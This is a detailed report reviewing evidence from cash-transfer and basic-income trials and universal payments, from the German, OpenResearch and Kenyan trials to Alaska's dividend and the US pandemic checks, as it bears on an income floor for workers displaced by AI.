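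At the start, 94% of participants were in paid work, averaging about 38 hours a week, and they took home a little over €1,900 a month. They are more like the office workers whose jobs AI might threaten than the Finns are, although they still had their jobs. The researchers excluded anyone on long-term unemployment benefits, because the state would have cut those benefits in response to the payment.

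*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) used employers' reports to the social security system and surveys every six months. Recipients were as likely to have a job as the control group. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% moved from full-time to part-time work, though either result could be due to chance. Recipients' hours rose during the trial, but by less than the control group's.

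The German trial had only 107 recipients, so its estimates are too imprecise to prove that cash does not discourage work, although many people have taken them as proof. DW, the German broadcaster, said the trial had dispelled a myth about laziness. The data are consistent with anything from a 5-point fall in employment to a rise of nearly as much, so they don't rule out a fall of about 4 points, like the one in the OpenResearch trial. The German estimate for hours is within the American range of 1 to 2. The cost to employers of recipients' pay, including taxes and social contributions, fell by about €145 a month, or 12 cents for each euro paid out. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' own income fell by 16 cents per dollar. The two trials' results are more alike than their headlines, and differ mainly on whether people leave work entirely.

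The German state lost about €94 a month per recipient in income tax and social contributions, close to 8% of the payment. In the OpenResearch trial, lost tax came to about 4% of the payment. German workers and employers together pay around 40% of wages in social contributions, so each hour not worked costs the public budget more in Germany.

The team had expected recipients to use the security of the payment to move to better jobs, but employers' records don't show that they changed jobs more often. Averaged over the three years, 21% of recipients were working for a new employer, compared with 25% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain. These figures conflict with DW's report that recipients changed jobs significantly more often. Recipients also sent fewer job applications, about 1 every six months compared with 1.5 in the control group. The share in training or education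 rose by about 3 percentage points, which chance could also explain.

The clearest effects were on saving and wellbeing. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients saved €779 a month, compared with €332 in the control group, so more than a third of the payment went into savings. They gave another 7% to 8% to family, friends and charities. They also spent €188 more a month on travel and 1.3 more hours a week with friends.

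Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations relative to the control group. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to above about two thirds of it. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.25. Across the surveys 6 and 18 months after the last payment, recipients kept an average of 91% of the overall gain in wellbeing, but the gain in satisfaction with income faded even while the payments continued.

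Participants reported all these outcomes themselves, and the control group knew they had missed out on €43,200, so disappointment could have inflated the gap. The control group's life satisfaction fell, which accounts for about a quarter of the measured effect. Their mental health barely changed, so the measured improvement in mental health came almost entirely from recipients. Bohmann and colleagues also checked whether recipients had become more supportive of basic income, as people trying to promote it might claim, and found no difference.

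American trials found no such lasting improvement. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments helped more because each supported one person living alone, whereas recipients in the OpenResearch trial shared $1,000 among an average of three people. They add that the German participants already had health insurance and some savings, so they could spend the money on changing their lives. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not test either by varying who got the money.

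### Kenya: whole villages

A trial in rural Kenya is the closest to a true UBI, because every adult in a chosen village gets the money. The charity GiveDirectly makes the payments. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* describes how researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups. In 44 villages, adults get about $0.75 a day, enough for the most basic needs, for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages got the same amount for two years. A third group received a lump sum, and the other 100 villages got nothing.

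*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reported results from the first years. Villages with the long-term payments had more businesses, mostly outside farming, with higher revenue and profits. People did not work less overall, but they moved from wage work to self-employment.

By the time of the study, the three designs had delivered the same amount of money, but their effects differed. Banerjee and colleagues found that the lump sums did at least as much for the local economy as the 12-year payments, while the two-year payments did noticeably less. A likely reason is that starting a business takes a large sum up front. At $0.75 a day, a woman who wanted a $400 sewing machine would have to save every cent for nearly 18 months, whereas a lump sum lets her buy it immediately. If she expects 12 years of payments, she can risk her savings on the machine because she can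 still buy food with the later payments. With only two years of payments, she has more reason to keep her savings.

Paying whole villages also lets researchers detect effects on the local economy that they would miss if they paid only scattered individuals. The 44 long-term villages have about 5,000 recipients, or some 110 each, so a typical village receives roughly $31,000 a year. That is enough to bring a shopkeeper new customers. It may also force employers to raise wages to keep workers who could now work for themselves, or let sellers raise prices. If only one villager in a hundred were paid, these effects would be too small to detect. Comparing recipients with their unpaid neighbors could also mislead, since neighbors who sold them goods would benefit too.

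The best Kenyan evidence on prices comes from a separate trial by Dennis Egger and colleagues, published in 2022, in which more than 10,500 poor households received one-off transfers of about $1,000. The transfers equalled more than 15% of local economic output, but prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, apparently because local businesses had the capacity to serve more customers. This finding does not carry over to markets such as apartments in a crowded city, where extra money can push up rents before new housing can be built.

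The growth in business may not carry over to workers displaced by AI either. Kenyan villagers had little capital, and many could start trading with a few hundred dollars. Neither the German nor the OpenResearch recipients started measurably more businesses. The more useful result for an income floor is that the same money affected behavior differently depending on how long people expected it to last.

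### What no trial has tested

No trial has made payments that are permanent, nationwide and funded by taxes on the same population, at a time when jobs are scarce.

A permanent payment would probably reduce work by more than a temporary one of the same size. A German recipient who spread the €43,200 over the next fifty years would have an extra €864 a year, while a permanent payment would provide €14,400 a year, about 17 times as much. People don't plan that precisely, but recipients who saved more than a third of the money were evidently treating part of it as temporary. The longer Seattle and Denver plans also reduced work more than the shorter ones. Alaska's permanent dividend seems not to have reduced employment, but it is far smaller. A permanent payment may also have benefits, because it is risky to start a long degree on a payment that lasts only three years. Its effect on wellbeing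 is unknown. German recipients got used to the extra income, but their other gains lasted.

The effect of paying everyone in a country is harder to predict. The German trial had 107 recipients in a country of more than 80 million people, so no employer had reason to change what it paid. If every worker had €1,200 a month to fall back on, employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. Or they might be able to pay less, because workers with another income may care less about the wage and more about a short commute or decent hours. Bernhard and colleagues built a model of job search and found that basic income could shift the bargain between workers and employers in either direction. Their survey showed little change in the pay cut that workers would tolerate before quitting, but that reflects the bargaining position of a few people in an otherwise unchanged labor market. Social pressure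 to work could also weaken. A recipient may feel awkward about stopping work while all her friends go to the office, but less so if several of them have stopped too. That would make the national fall in work larger than the trials suggest.

The taxes needed to fund a national scheme would probably reduce work further. Finland left income tax unchanged for trial recipients, and VATT, the state economic research institute, concluded that the trial improved the reward for work more than any realistic national policy could. As a rough calculation, suppose Finland paid everyone €560 a month and raised taxes on earnings so that a full-time worker on the median wage of about €3,200 a month came out even. The extra tax would be 560 ÷ 3,200 = 17.5% of earnings. Someone taking the €2,000 job would then lose about 60% of the pay, compared with 42.5% in the trial and 65.5% under the ordinary rules, so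 about three quarters of the trial's improvement would disappear.

For middle earners, the tax would also shrink the benefits that the German trial measured. Ben, in the earlier example, receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 in new tax, so he has no extra money to save or spend on travel. He might still feel safer knowing that the payment would continue if he lost his job, but no trial has measured the value of that reassurance alone. People who earn more than Ben might work more because they would end up poorer, or less because they would keep less of each extra dollar. It is uncertain which effect would be larger.

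The Finnish result would probably be even weaker if jobs were scarce. Finland's economy was growing, and the share of the control group in work rose from 8% to 18% during the first year. A stronger reason to take a job has little effect when there are few jobs to take. For the same reason, it is unclear whether extra cash would discourage work as much as it did in the American trials.

It is unclear how a payment would affect the wellbeing of people without wages. Money matters more to them, but the German recipients felt better while nearly all of them kept working, and a job also provides company and daily structure. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) describes a pilot in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that offered a guaranteed job to residents who had been out of work for nine months. Almost everyone accepted, and participants reported large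 improvements in social contact, daily structure and recognition. The net public cost was about €220 a month per participant, for an average income gain of €153, so it was an expensive way to deliver money. The pilot covered only one town, which the researchers compared with similar ones, but it suggests that a payment alone may not replace what long-term unemployed people have lost.

Of these trials, the one in Kenya came closest to a slump, during the Covid pandemic. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that villagers who received the payments suffered modestly less hunger, sickness and depression than those who didn't. The extra income from their new businesses disappeared. Villagers in rural Kenya had little else to fall back on, so a similar payment would probably do less for Ana while she was drawing unemployment insurance.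 It could do more for a 22-year-old who had never been hired and had no insurance.

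## Health, wellbeing and children in the cash trials

The German recipients were still happier and less distressed 18 months after their last payment. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial also felt better, but only for about the first of their three years of payments. Workers displaced by AI might need help for much longer than a year, so it matters why the improvement stopped.

### One good year in Illinois and Texas

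When they enrolled, 29% of the OpenResearch participants had no health insurance, 27% had skipped medical care because of the cost, and more than 15% scored as highly stressed on a standard questionnaire. That left plenty of room for an extra $1,000 a month to help. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers participants' health, and *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) covers their finances.

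| Recipients compared with the control group | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Lower by almost 0.1 standard deviations | No clear difference | If anything, higher |
| Having enough to eat | Much better | Gain faded | No difference |
| Sense of financial wellbeing | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Net worth | Not measured | About $1,000 higher | About $2,800 lower |

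Stress fell more in some groups than it did on average. In the first year, parents who received the cash were 20% less likely than parents in the control group to report high stress, and the poorest parents were 31% less likely, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2025).

Averaged over the three years, with most weight on the later ones, mental health did not improve. Miller and colleagues ruled out a gain larger than 0.03 standard deviations, about a tenth of the gain the German team measured.

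Physical health did not improve either. Nurses took blood from 1,206 participants around the end of the trial and measured their blood pressure. Blood sugar, cholesterol and blood pressure looked the same in the two groups. For participants' own ratings of their physical health, the team could rule out a gain above 0.02 standard deviations. If money alone had caused richer participants to be healthier than poorer ones before the trial, the payments should have raised the ratings by about 0.08 standard deviations. But the participants were about 30 years old on average, and diabetes and heart disease take longer than three years to develop. Deaths were so rare that the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a cut in deaths of more than three quarters.

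Recipients used more medical care, spending about $20 a month more on it. They were about 10% more likely to see a dentist in a given year, and their emergency department visits rose by 19% and their hospital stays by 23%. Some of this may be treatment they had put off, which could bring benefits later. It could also reflect new problems, since recipients drank alcohol slightly more often, though fewer of them said drinking got in the way of their responsibilities. Miller and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, and the drinking results could be due to chance.

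### Savings and debt

Before the trial, the median participant had a net worth of roughly zero, and only 61% had at least $100 in savings. Putting money aside can help a household get through a bad month after the payments stop, but most recipients did not manage to do this. By the second year they had nearly $2,000 more in financial assets than the control group, but by the end the gap had shrunk to about $500. Their debts kept growing, mainly through car loans and mortgages.

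These estimates are imprecise, but Bartik and colleagues ruled out an average gain in net worth of more than about $5,600. Recipients got $34,200 more than the control group over the three years, so they kept at most a sixth of the extra money as wealth.

While the payments lasted, recipient households' monthly spending varied about 20% less than the control group's, and recipients were more confident that they could cover an unexpected bill. They were also more likely to move to a new home. They were no more confident about having enough for retirement, and they missed no fewer debt payments.

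### What the money did for children

Baby's First Years is the main American trial of cash for infants. In 2018 and 2019, its researchers recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from maternity wards in four US cities. They randomly assigned 400 to get $333 a month and the other 600 to get $20 a month.

In January 2022 Sonya Troller-Renfree and colleagues reported that one-year-olds in the $333 group had more high-frequency brain activity, which earlier research had linked to better language and thinking skills. The team had recordings from only 435 babies because the pandemic had stopped home visits. In a sample that size, chance alone can produce a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations. The gaps the team found were about that large, and were no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several kinds of brain activity. Many news reports nevertheless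 treated the result as proof that cash changes babies' brains.

The effect was no longer evident when the children were four. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues assessed 891 of the families for *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* (2025). They found no significant effect on language, self-control and planning, social and emotional problems, or high-frequency brain activity, nor on three further outcomes, including early reading skills.

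Defenders of cash payments have given several reasons not to make too much of this. The New Republic's *Cash Payments Were Never Meant to Be a Cure-All for Poor Americans* argues that other money these families received during the trial probably muted the effect of the $333. That is plausible, but both groups could get the other money, so the gap between them stayed at $313 a month. Economic Security Project's *The Case for Cash Remains Strong* (2025) replies that Baby's First Years is one of more than 160 pilots over the past decade. This is a poor argument because most of those pilots were far smaller and did not test children.

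A better reason for caution is that benefits can take decades to appear. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, who studied the children in the OpenResearch trial, cite research on American babies born just before the end of the year. Their parents could claim them on that year's tax return and so got a larger refund during the baby's first year. Those babies did better at school and earned more as adults. Noble and colleagues' sample of 891 was also too small to detect a very small benefit, since chance can produce a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations in a sample of that size.

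The OpenResearch trial covered more than 4,000 children of all ages and paid three times as much. In Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, recipients spent 12.6% more on things for their children and supervised them more closely. Recipients' scores on a parenting questionnaire rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, with larger gains among the poorest parents. These gains kept growing after the relief from stress had faded.

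School records showed no consistent change in attendance, test scores or discipline. Parents who got the money reported more stress and behavior problems in their children, especially girls. The team suggests that these parents watched their children more closely and so noticed more problems. The discipline records fit that explanation, but they would not show whether a child was quietly unhappy.

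### How much weight Stockton can bear

The guaranteed income pilot in Stockton, California, which supporters often cite as evidence that cash improves mental health, is weak evidence of a lasting gain. It paid $500 a month for two years from February 2019. Evidence for Action's *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) reports better health both before and during the pandemic, but better psychological health only before it. The pandemic reached California about 13 months into the payments. This pattern of a good first year resembles the one in Illinois and Texas.

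The pilot was also small, with 131 recipients and a comparison group of 200 (West and Castro 2023, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*). Groups of that size can differ by about 0.22 standard deviations by chance. If Stockton's recipients had felt the same relief as OpenResearch's did in their first year, the pilot would usually have missed it. When a small trial does find a significant effect, its estimate is likely to be too large, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

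High dropout can make a trial's results less reliable than a small sample would. In the large Los Angeles trial, recipients of $1,000 a month reported worse mental and physical health than the control group. The payments seem unlikely to have caused this. The trial lost 55% of its participants, so the gap may instead reflect differences between the people still answering in each group.

Researchers can also use hospital records instead of surveys. Chelsea's recipients reported no better health than the control group, but their records showed fewer emergency visits, particularly for drug and alcohol problems. That contradicts the OpenResearch result, which relied on participants' memories. Chelsea's payments lasted only nine months, during the worst part of the pandemic, so its result may not hold in ordinary times.

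Disappointment at missing out on the payments can also bias self-reports, which was a risk in the German trial. The OpenResearch recruiters reduced this risk by never mentioning the $1,000 to applicants.

### Why the gains faded

Inflation might have shrunk the gains by a tenth or so, but it could not have erased them. US consumer prices rose by about 18% between the first OpenResearch payment and the last, so the final $1,000 bought what about $850 had bought at the start. By the middle of the second year, when the relief from stress had already gone, the payment was still worth roughly $900 at the original prices.

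The approaching end of the payments explains the third-year results better than the second-year ones. OpenResearch found that financial stress rose sharply among parents in the final months. Recipients' sense of financial wellbeing also held up for two years, then fell as they ran down their savings. But stress had returned to the control group's level when recipients still had at least a year of payments left. The German recipients also knew when their payments would end, and their gains lasted.

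Recipients also took on new commitments. By the third year they were spending $58 a month more on housing than the control group, and across the trial their minimum debt payments were about $50 a month higher. Their households had also given up about $267 a month in earnings. Together these amounts account for about $375 of the extra $950. The remaining $575 is still a large sum for a low-income family, but a household that has moved to a better apartment and cut its hours has less money to spare than the size of the payment suggests. The German recipients, who lived alone and saved more than a third of their money, had more to spare.

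The gains may have shrunk because people got used to having more money. In Germany, satisfaction with income faded while the payments continued, which fits this explanation. The Stockton and OpenResearch trials began almost two years apart, yet the psychological gains in both were limited to the first year, which also suggests that the newness of the money mattered rather than the date. Adaptation is a poor explanation for the change in food security, though, because people still notice when they run out of groceries. The pandemic probably contributed there, since extra cash did most to make up for lost work in the first year of the OpenResearch payments, and the control group's finances recovered afterwards.

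The $1,000 a month may have been too little to improve health. OpenResearch itself concluded in 2024 that cash alone cannot fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or the high cost of housing. Health seemed to improve only among people who had been skipping medical care before the trial, and that change could be due to chance. Larger sums might not improve health either. Miller and colleagues cite two studies comparing winners of bigger and smaller lottery prizes that found no effect on health, and one that found winners rated their own health higher.

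No trial has separated these causes by varying the length or size of the payments while measuring wellbeing. A permanent floor would remove the dread of the last payment, but if the gains in wellbeing faded mainly because people adapted to the money, they would fade under a permanent floor too.

### Losing the work as well as the wage

Most recipients had jobs during the German and US trials, but displaced workers would have lost theirs. Long before AI, researchers had found that losing a job hurts people more than the lost pay can explain.

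A 1998 study by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed the same German men over several years and found that their satisfaction with life fell sharply when they lost a job, by much more than the fall in income would predict. The study compared each man with himself, so the drop cannot be due to gloomy people being more likely to lose their jobs. In 2009 Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined more than 300 studies and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people in work. Some of that gap exists because poor mental health makes it harder to keep a job, but studies that followed people over time also found that distress rose after a job loss and fell when people found work.

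The closest thing to a direct test of whether work improves wellbeing beyond the money it brings is a 2022 study by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues in refugee camps in Bangladesh. It randomly offered some Rohingya refugees eight weeks of paid work and gave others about the same money without the work. The people who worked gained much more in wellbeing than those who only got the cash, and about two thirds of them said they would work another week without pay. Refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill the day, so work may be worth more to them than to an American with friends, hobbies and a car.

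Part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from the expectation that people should work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they were no busier and little richer. They had joined a group that nobody expects to work. This gives some reason to hope that a payment to everyone, with no duty to look for a job, would damage self-respect less than a benefit for people who have failed to find one. The Finnish recipients, who no longer had to show that they were looking for work, also reported less depression, although few of them answered the survey.

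Mass displacement could make unemployment easier or harder to bear. In a 2003 study of British data, Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were also out of work. If AI put half an office out of work, those workers might blame themselves less. But they would still lose the company and routine that the Austrian job guarantee gave back to its participants.

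A more basic difference from displacement is that the trials gave people more money than they had before. Ana would go from a $50,000 salary to a $12,000 floor, leaving her $38,000 a year worse off. The floor would spare her some of the stress of having no money at all, and the first-year results on food and stress suggest that this would be a substantial benefit. No cash trial has measured how people feel after losing that much income and moving onto a guaranteed one.

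## Payments already made to whole populations

Most cash trials paid a few hundred or a few thousand people for a few years. Some governments have paid nearly all their residents, and one Native American tribe has paid nearly all its members, in two cases for decades. These programs had no randomly chosen control group, so their effects are harder to measure. But they show how a whole economy responds when everyone has more money, how quickly an agency can pay millions of people, and whether politicians keep paying when budgets tighten.

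### How Alaska turns oil into a yearly payment

In the 1970s Alaska's legislators quickly spent an oil windfall of nearly $900 million. Voters responded in 1976 by creating the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil royalties in shares, bonds and property. The state constitution lets lawmakers spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Governor Jay Hammond wanted residents to have a stake in protecting the fund, and in 1982 the state began paying them a yearly dividend.

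A formula in Alaska law takes about a tenth of what the fund earned over the past five years and divides it equally among eligible residents. In 2016 the formula produced $1.3 billion, or about $2,050 each. Anyone who has lived in the state for a year can apply, though some people in prison for felonies don't qualify. Children get the same amount as adults. About 90% of residents receive the dividend.

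The dividend is universal but small. The average household received about $3,900 a year over the program's first three decades, about a third of the $12,000 floor that Ana alone would get in the earlier example. It also arrives once a year, in October, so it can't cover the rent every month.

### Work in Alaska

Nearly every Alaskan gets the dividend, so researchers cannot compare recipients with neighbors who don't get it. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted blend of other states, a method called synthetic control. If 64% of Alaskans had jobs before the dividend, for example, a blend that gave 60% of the weight to a state with a 60% employment rate and 40% to a state with a 70% rate would match it. They also matched age, sex, education and industry over 1977 to 1981. The best blend for employment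 combined Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate was almost identical to that of the blend of other states. The share of its population working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher than in the comparison group for that measure, a rise of 17%, mostly among married women. To see how often chance produces such gaps, Jones and Marinescu repeated the analysis 1,836 times as if the dividend had begun in other states or years. Only 2% of these repeats produced a part-time gap as large as Alaska's.

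Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu argue that two effects of Alaska's annual payments to residents on employment offset each other. Using a study of Swedish lottery winners, they estimated that the extra income should have reduced employment by 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spent the money in local shops and restaurants, which should have raised employment by about 1 percentage point.

The explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it because they are consistent with anything from a 3-point fall in employment to a 3-point rise. If Alaskans had responded to each dollar as recipients in the OpenResearch trial did, employment would have fallen by about 1.4 points, well within that range.

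The comparison group also depends on technical choices. When Jones and Marinescu used one blend of states for both outcomes, employment rose by 3.2 points and the increase in part-time work could have been due to chance. In *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026) ran simulations based on Alaskan data and found that estimates can change with apparently trivial decisions, such as which age group to leave out of the matching. They also note that Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980, just before the first dividend. Jones and Marinescu found no effect of the repeal on employment, but they had very few years of data to test for one.

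In *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023) compared work in Alaska before and after each October dividend, rather than comparing Alaska with other states. They also checked whether work changed more in years with a bigger dividend. For each extra $1,000 per person, employed women worked 1.25 fewer hours a week over the following months, with the largest drop among mothers of young children. Men became 1.7 percentage points more likely to have a job, probably because businesses hired to meet the extra demand. Together, these effects reduced the work Alaskans did over the year by about 0.8%.

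Jones and Marinescu studied the effects of decades of dividends on Alaska, while Bibler and colleagues studied the effects of a larger check over one winter. Residents may already work shorter hours because they count on a dividend every year, and the study by Bibler and colleagues would not detect that adjustment.

*Control VAR* (2025), which compares Alaska month by month with the same six states, also supports the idea that spending creates jobs. When the dividend was $1,000 larger, payroll jobs rose by about 0.8% within two years, and by about 1.7% in leisure and hospitality, while the share of Alaskans with a job did not change significantly. The paper also shows that an analysis of Alaska alone can mislead, because the largest dividends followed stock-market booms, which came before the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Without comparison states, the dividend would appear to have caused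 the job losses that followed.

These results suggest that a small, permanent payment does not greatly reduce employment. They don't carry over directly to a national UBI, because Alaska's money comes from investments around the world. A government that taxed Ben $12,000 to pay Ana $12,000 would reduce his spending while increasing hers, so the boost to local businesses would be smaller.

The dividend also reduces poverty. According to *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (2024), about 10% of Alaskan children live in poor families, and up to 15% would without the dividend. This effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the dividend's value. Devitt describes an 11-year study that found no increase in traumatic injuries or deaths, which critics feared would result from people spending a large lump sum on drink or drugs.

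### The fight over the dividend since 2016

Alaska followed the dividend formula until 2015. Then oil prices collapsed, and the state, which had no income tax, faced a multibillion-dollar deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, cutting it from an estimated $2,052 to $1,022 (*Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022*, Anchorage Daily News, 2016). According to McFarland (2016), he argued that the formula would have made the dividend the state's biggest expense, ahead of education, and that the fund's spendable earnings could run out within four years, which would end the dividend.

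State senator Bill Wielechowski sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court sided with Walker, ruling that lawmakers must approve the dividend in each year's budget and that the governor can veto it like other spending. Justice Daniel Winfree wrote that the answer was "found only in the language of the Alaska Constitution", Courthouse News reported. The constitution protects the fund's principal but does not guarantee anyone a payment.

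In 2018 the legislature limited the yearly withdrawal from the fund to 5% of its value. Lawmakers pay for both the dividend and public services out of that withdrawal, so a larger dividend now leaves less for services. The fund pays for more than half of state operations. In 2025, 5% of the $83 billion fund was about $4 billion. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900 that year, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). At about 685,000 recipients, that would have cost $2.7 billion and left little more than $1 billion for schools, health care and everything else the fund supports. Lawmakers approved $1,000 instead, the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which is about $3,300 in 2025 prices.

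Lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020, as the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) points out, and the 2026 payment fits the pattern:

| Year without a state election | Payment | Election year | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,114 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | 2026 | $1,200 |

Oil prices explain part of this, since all three election-year payments included a one-time energy payment funded by high oil revenue. In 2026 the state added $200 to a $1,000 dividend because the Iran war had pushed up the price of oil, according to Sabbatini (2026), *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*. Whatever the motives, an Alaskan family can't predict next year's payment to within $500 a person.

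Cutting an equal payment takes the same amount from everyone, so it takes the largest share of income from the poorest. Keithley (2026) campaigns against cuts to Alaska's dividend on these grounds in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*. A family of four that received $1,000 each instead of $3,900 lost $11,600, which is 19% of a $60,000 income but only 4% of a $300,000 income. An income tax that raised the same money would take much more from the richer family, but bringing back the tax would be politically difficult.

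Walker ran for governor again in 2026. In June he proposed abolishing the dividend after a final payment of $10,000 a person (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). The state has paid a dividend every year since 1982, but the amount now depends on a yearly budget fight, so residents can rely on getting something without knowing how much.

### Casino profits and Iranian fuel money

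The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared casino profits equally among its members since 1996. In the early years each adult received about $4,000 a year, and the tribe held children's shares in trust until they grew up. Researchers happened to have been following 1,420 local children since 1993, about a quarter of them Native American, which allowed them to compare families that got the money with neighbors who did not.

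In 2010 Randall Akee and colleagues reported that, in the poorest families, an extra $4,000 a year in casino payments led to about one more year of education by age 21. At 16 and 17, these children were also 22% less likely to have committed a minor crime. Parents did not work less. Baby's First Years found no clear benefits for young children. The results may differ because the casino payments continued year after year and researchers followed the children into adulthood. The casino also brought jobs and money for tribal services, so the payments may not explain all the gains. Jones and Marinescu point out that the payments went to a small share of the local population, so they provide little evidence about the effects of paying everyone in an economy.

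In December 2010 Iran's government sharply raised the price of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had been selling far below cost, and compensated the public with cash. Every person whose household had registered got 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time. The payments came to more than a quarter of the typical household's income. The government had asked families to register in advance and opened millions of bank accounts. It deposited the first payment before prices went up but did not let families withdraw the money until the day they rose.

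A 2018 study by Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei followed the same households through the first year of payments and found no overall fall in work. People in their twenties may have worked a little less, while some service workers worked more. This is good evidence that a large universal payment need not cause a large, immediate fall in work. However, most Iranians were also paying much more for fuel and bread, so many were not much richer.

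The government never raised the basic payment in line with prices. By 2019 consumer prices were roughly five times their 2010 level, so 455,000 rials bought about a fifth as much as in 2010. International sanctions caused much of this inflation, but the payments also contributed at first. They cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in, and the central bank covered part of the gap. In 2014 the government asked better-off Iranians to give up the money voluntarily, but about 73 million people signed up again and only 2.4 million declined. Inflation cut the program far more than this appeal did. An income floor therefore needs a rule that raises it with prices, though Alaska's experience suggests that even a rule written into law may not be enough.

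### American relief checks

During the Covid pandemic, the US government sent payments to most of its population three times. Congress approved $1,200 per adult in March 2020, $600 per person that December and $1,400 per person in March 2021. People with higher incomes received smaller payments or none. The three rounds cost about $800 billion in total.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, already had bank details for millions of people it had paid refunds to. The first deposits arrived about two weeks after the president signed the law. By early June 2020 the IRS had sent 159 million payments, 120 million of them by direct deposit. Later rounds were faster, and in March 2021 it sent about 90 million payments within a week of the law. Some payments were made in error, including about 1.1 million to people who had died, which was less than 1% of the total.

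The IRS missed people who were not in its files, because Americans with very low incomes often don't have to file a tax return. It could pay retirees and disabled people automatically from Social Security records, but the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that supports aid to low-income families, estimated that about 12 million others risked missing the first payment. They could claim it through a website that many had never heard of. The poorest working-age adults were therefore the hardest to reach.

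The income test caused a different problem, because the IRS checked income on old tax returns. A single person without children who earned $110,000 in 2019 and lost their job in March 2020 got nothing that spring, and had to claim the money on a tax return the following year. Ana, whose last return showed $50,000, would have received the full amount at once.

In a survey led by Olivier Coibion, recipients said they had spent about 40% of the first check, saved 30% and used 30% to pay off debt. Bank records showed that people with little in their accounts spent far more of the check in the first weeks than people with several thousand dollars.

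Such large payments can also raise prices nationwide. In 2022 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that pandemic support of all kinds had added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. Economists dispute the size of the effect, because shortages also drove up prices. Unlike the Kenyan businesses that absorbed one-off transfers, American factories and ports had little spare capacity in 2021. The government had also borrowed the money instead of raising taxes, which would have reduced other spending. If AI made goods cheap and plentiful, a payment to everyone might raise prices less.

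### The monthly child tax credit

The child tax credit normally lowers parents' tax bills once a year, and parents with no earnings get nothing from it. For 2021 Congress raised it from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six, and extended the full amount to the poorest families. From July to December the IRS paid half the credit in advance, up to $300 a month per child. The first payment reached about 35 million families four months after the law passed.

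Parents most often reported spending the money on food, clothes and school costs. After the first payment, the share of households that did not have enough to eat fell by about a quarter among those with children and did not change among those without. Child poverty, measured with benefits and tax credits counted as income, fell to a record low of 5.2% in 2021.

Kevin Corinth, Bruce Meyer and colleagues predicted that making the 2021 expanded child tax credit permanent would lead about 1.5 million parents to leave work, mainly because it would remove the old credit's reward for having a job. Elizabeth Ananat and colleagues found no significant change in employment during the monthly payments. But parents knew the program might end in December, so their response to six months of payments cannot establish how they would respond to a permanent program.

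The expanded child tax credit quickly reached tens of millions of families, but that did not keep it from ending. In November 2021 the House of Representatives passed a one-year extension, which needed the vote of every Democrat in the Senate. Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused because of the cost and because parents did not have to work to qualify. Child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022, partly because the relief checks had stopped too. Congress raised the ordinary credit to $2,200 in 2025, but parents with no earnings still get nothing, so if Ana had a child, she would lose the credit in the same year that she lost her salary.

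### New national payments and the need for a list

In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific nation of about 42,000 people, began paying resident citizens about $200 every three months from a trust fund that the United States helped build. People can choose a bank deposit, a paper check or digital tokens worth one dollar each. The government hopes the tokens will help on remote islands with no bank. At $800 a year, the payment is smaller than Alaska's, and it is too new for evidence on its effects on work or poverty.

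In July 2025 South Korea gave everyone a one-off credit of at least 150,000 won (about $110), and poorer people more, to spend at local businesses within four months. About nine in ten people had applied within two weeks, and many had the credit added to a bank card they already used.

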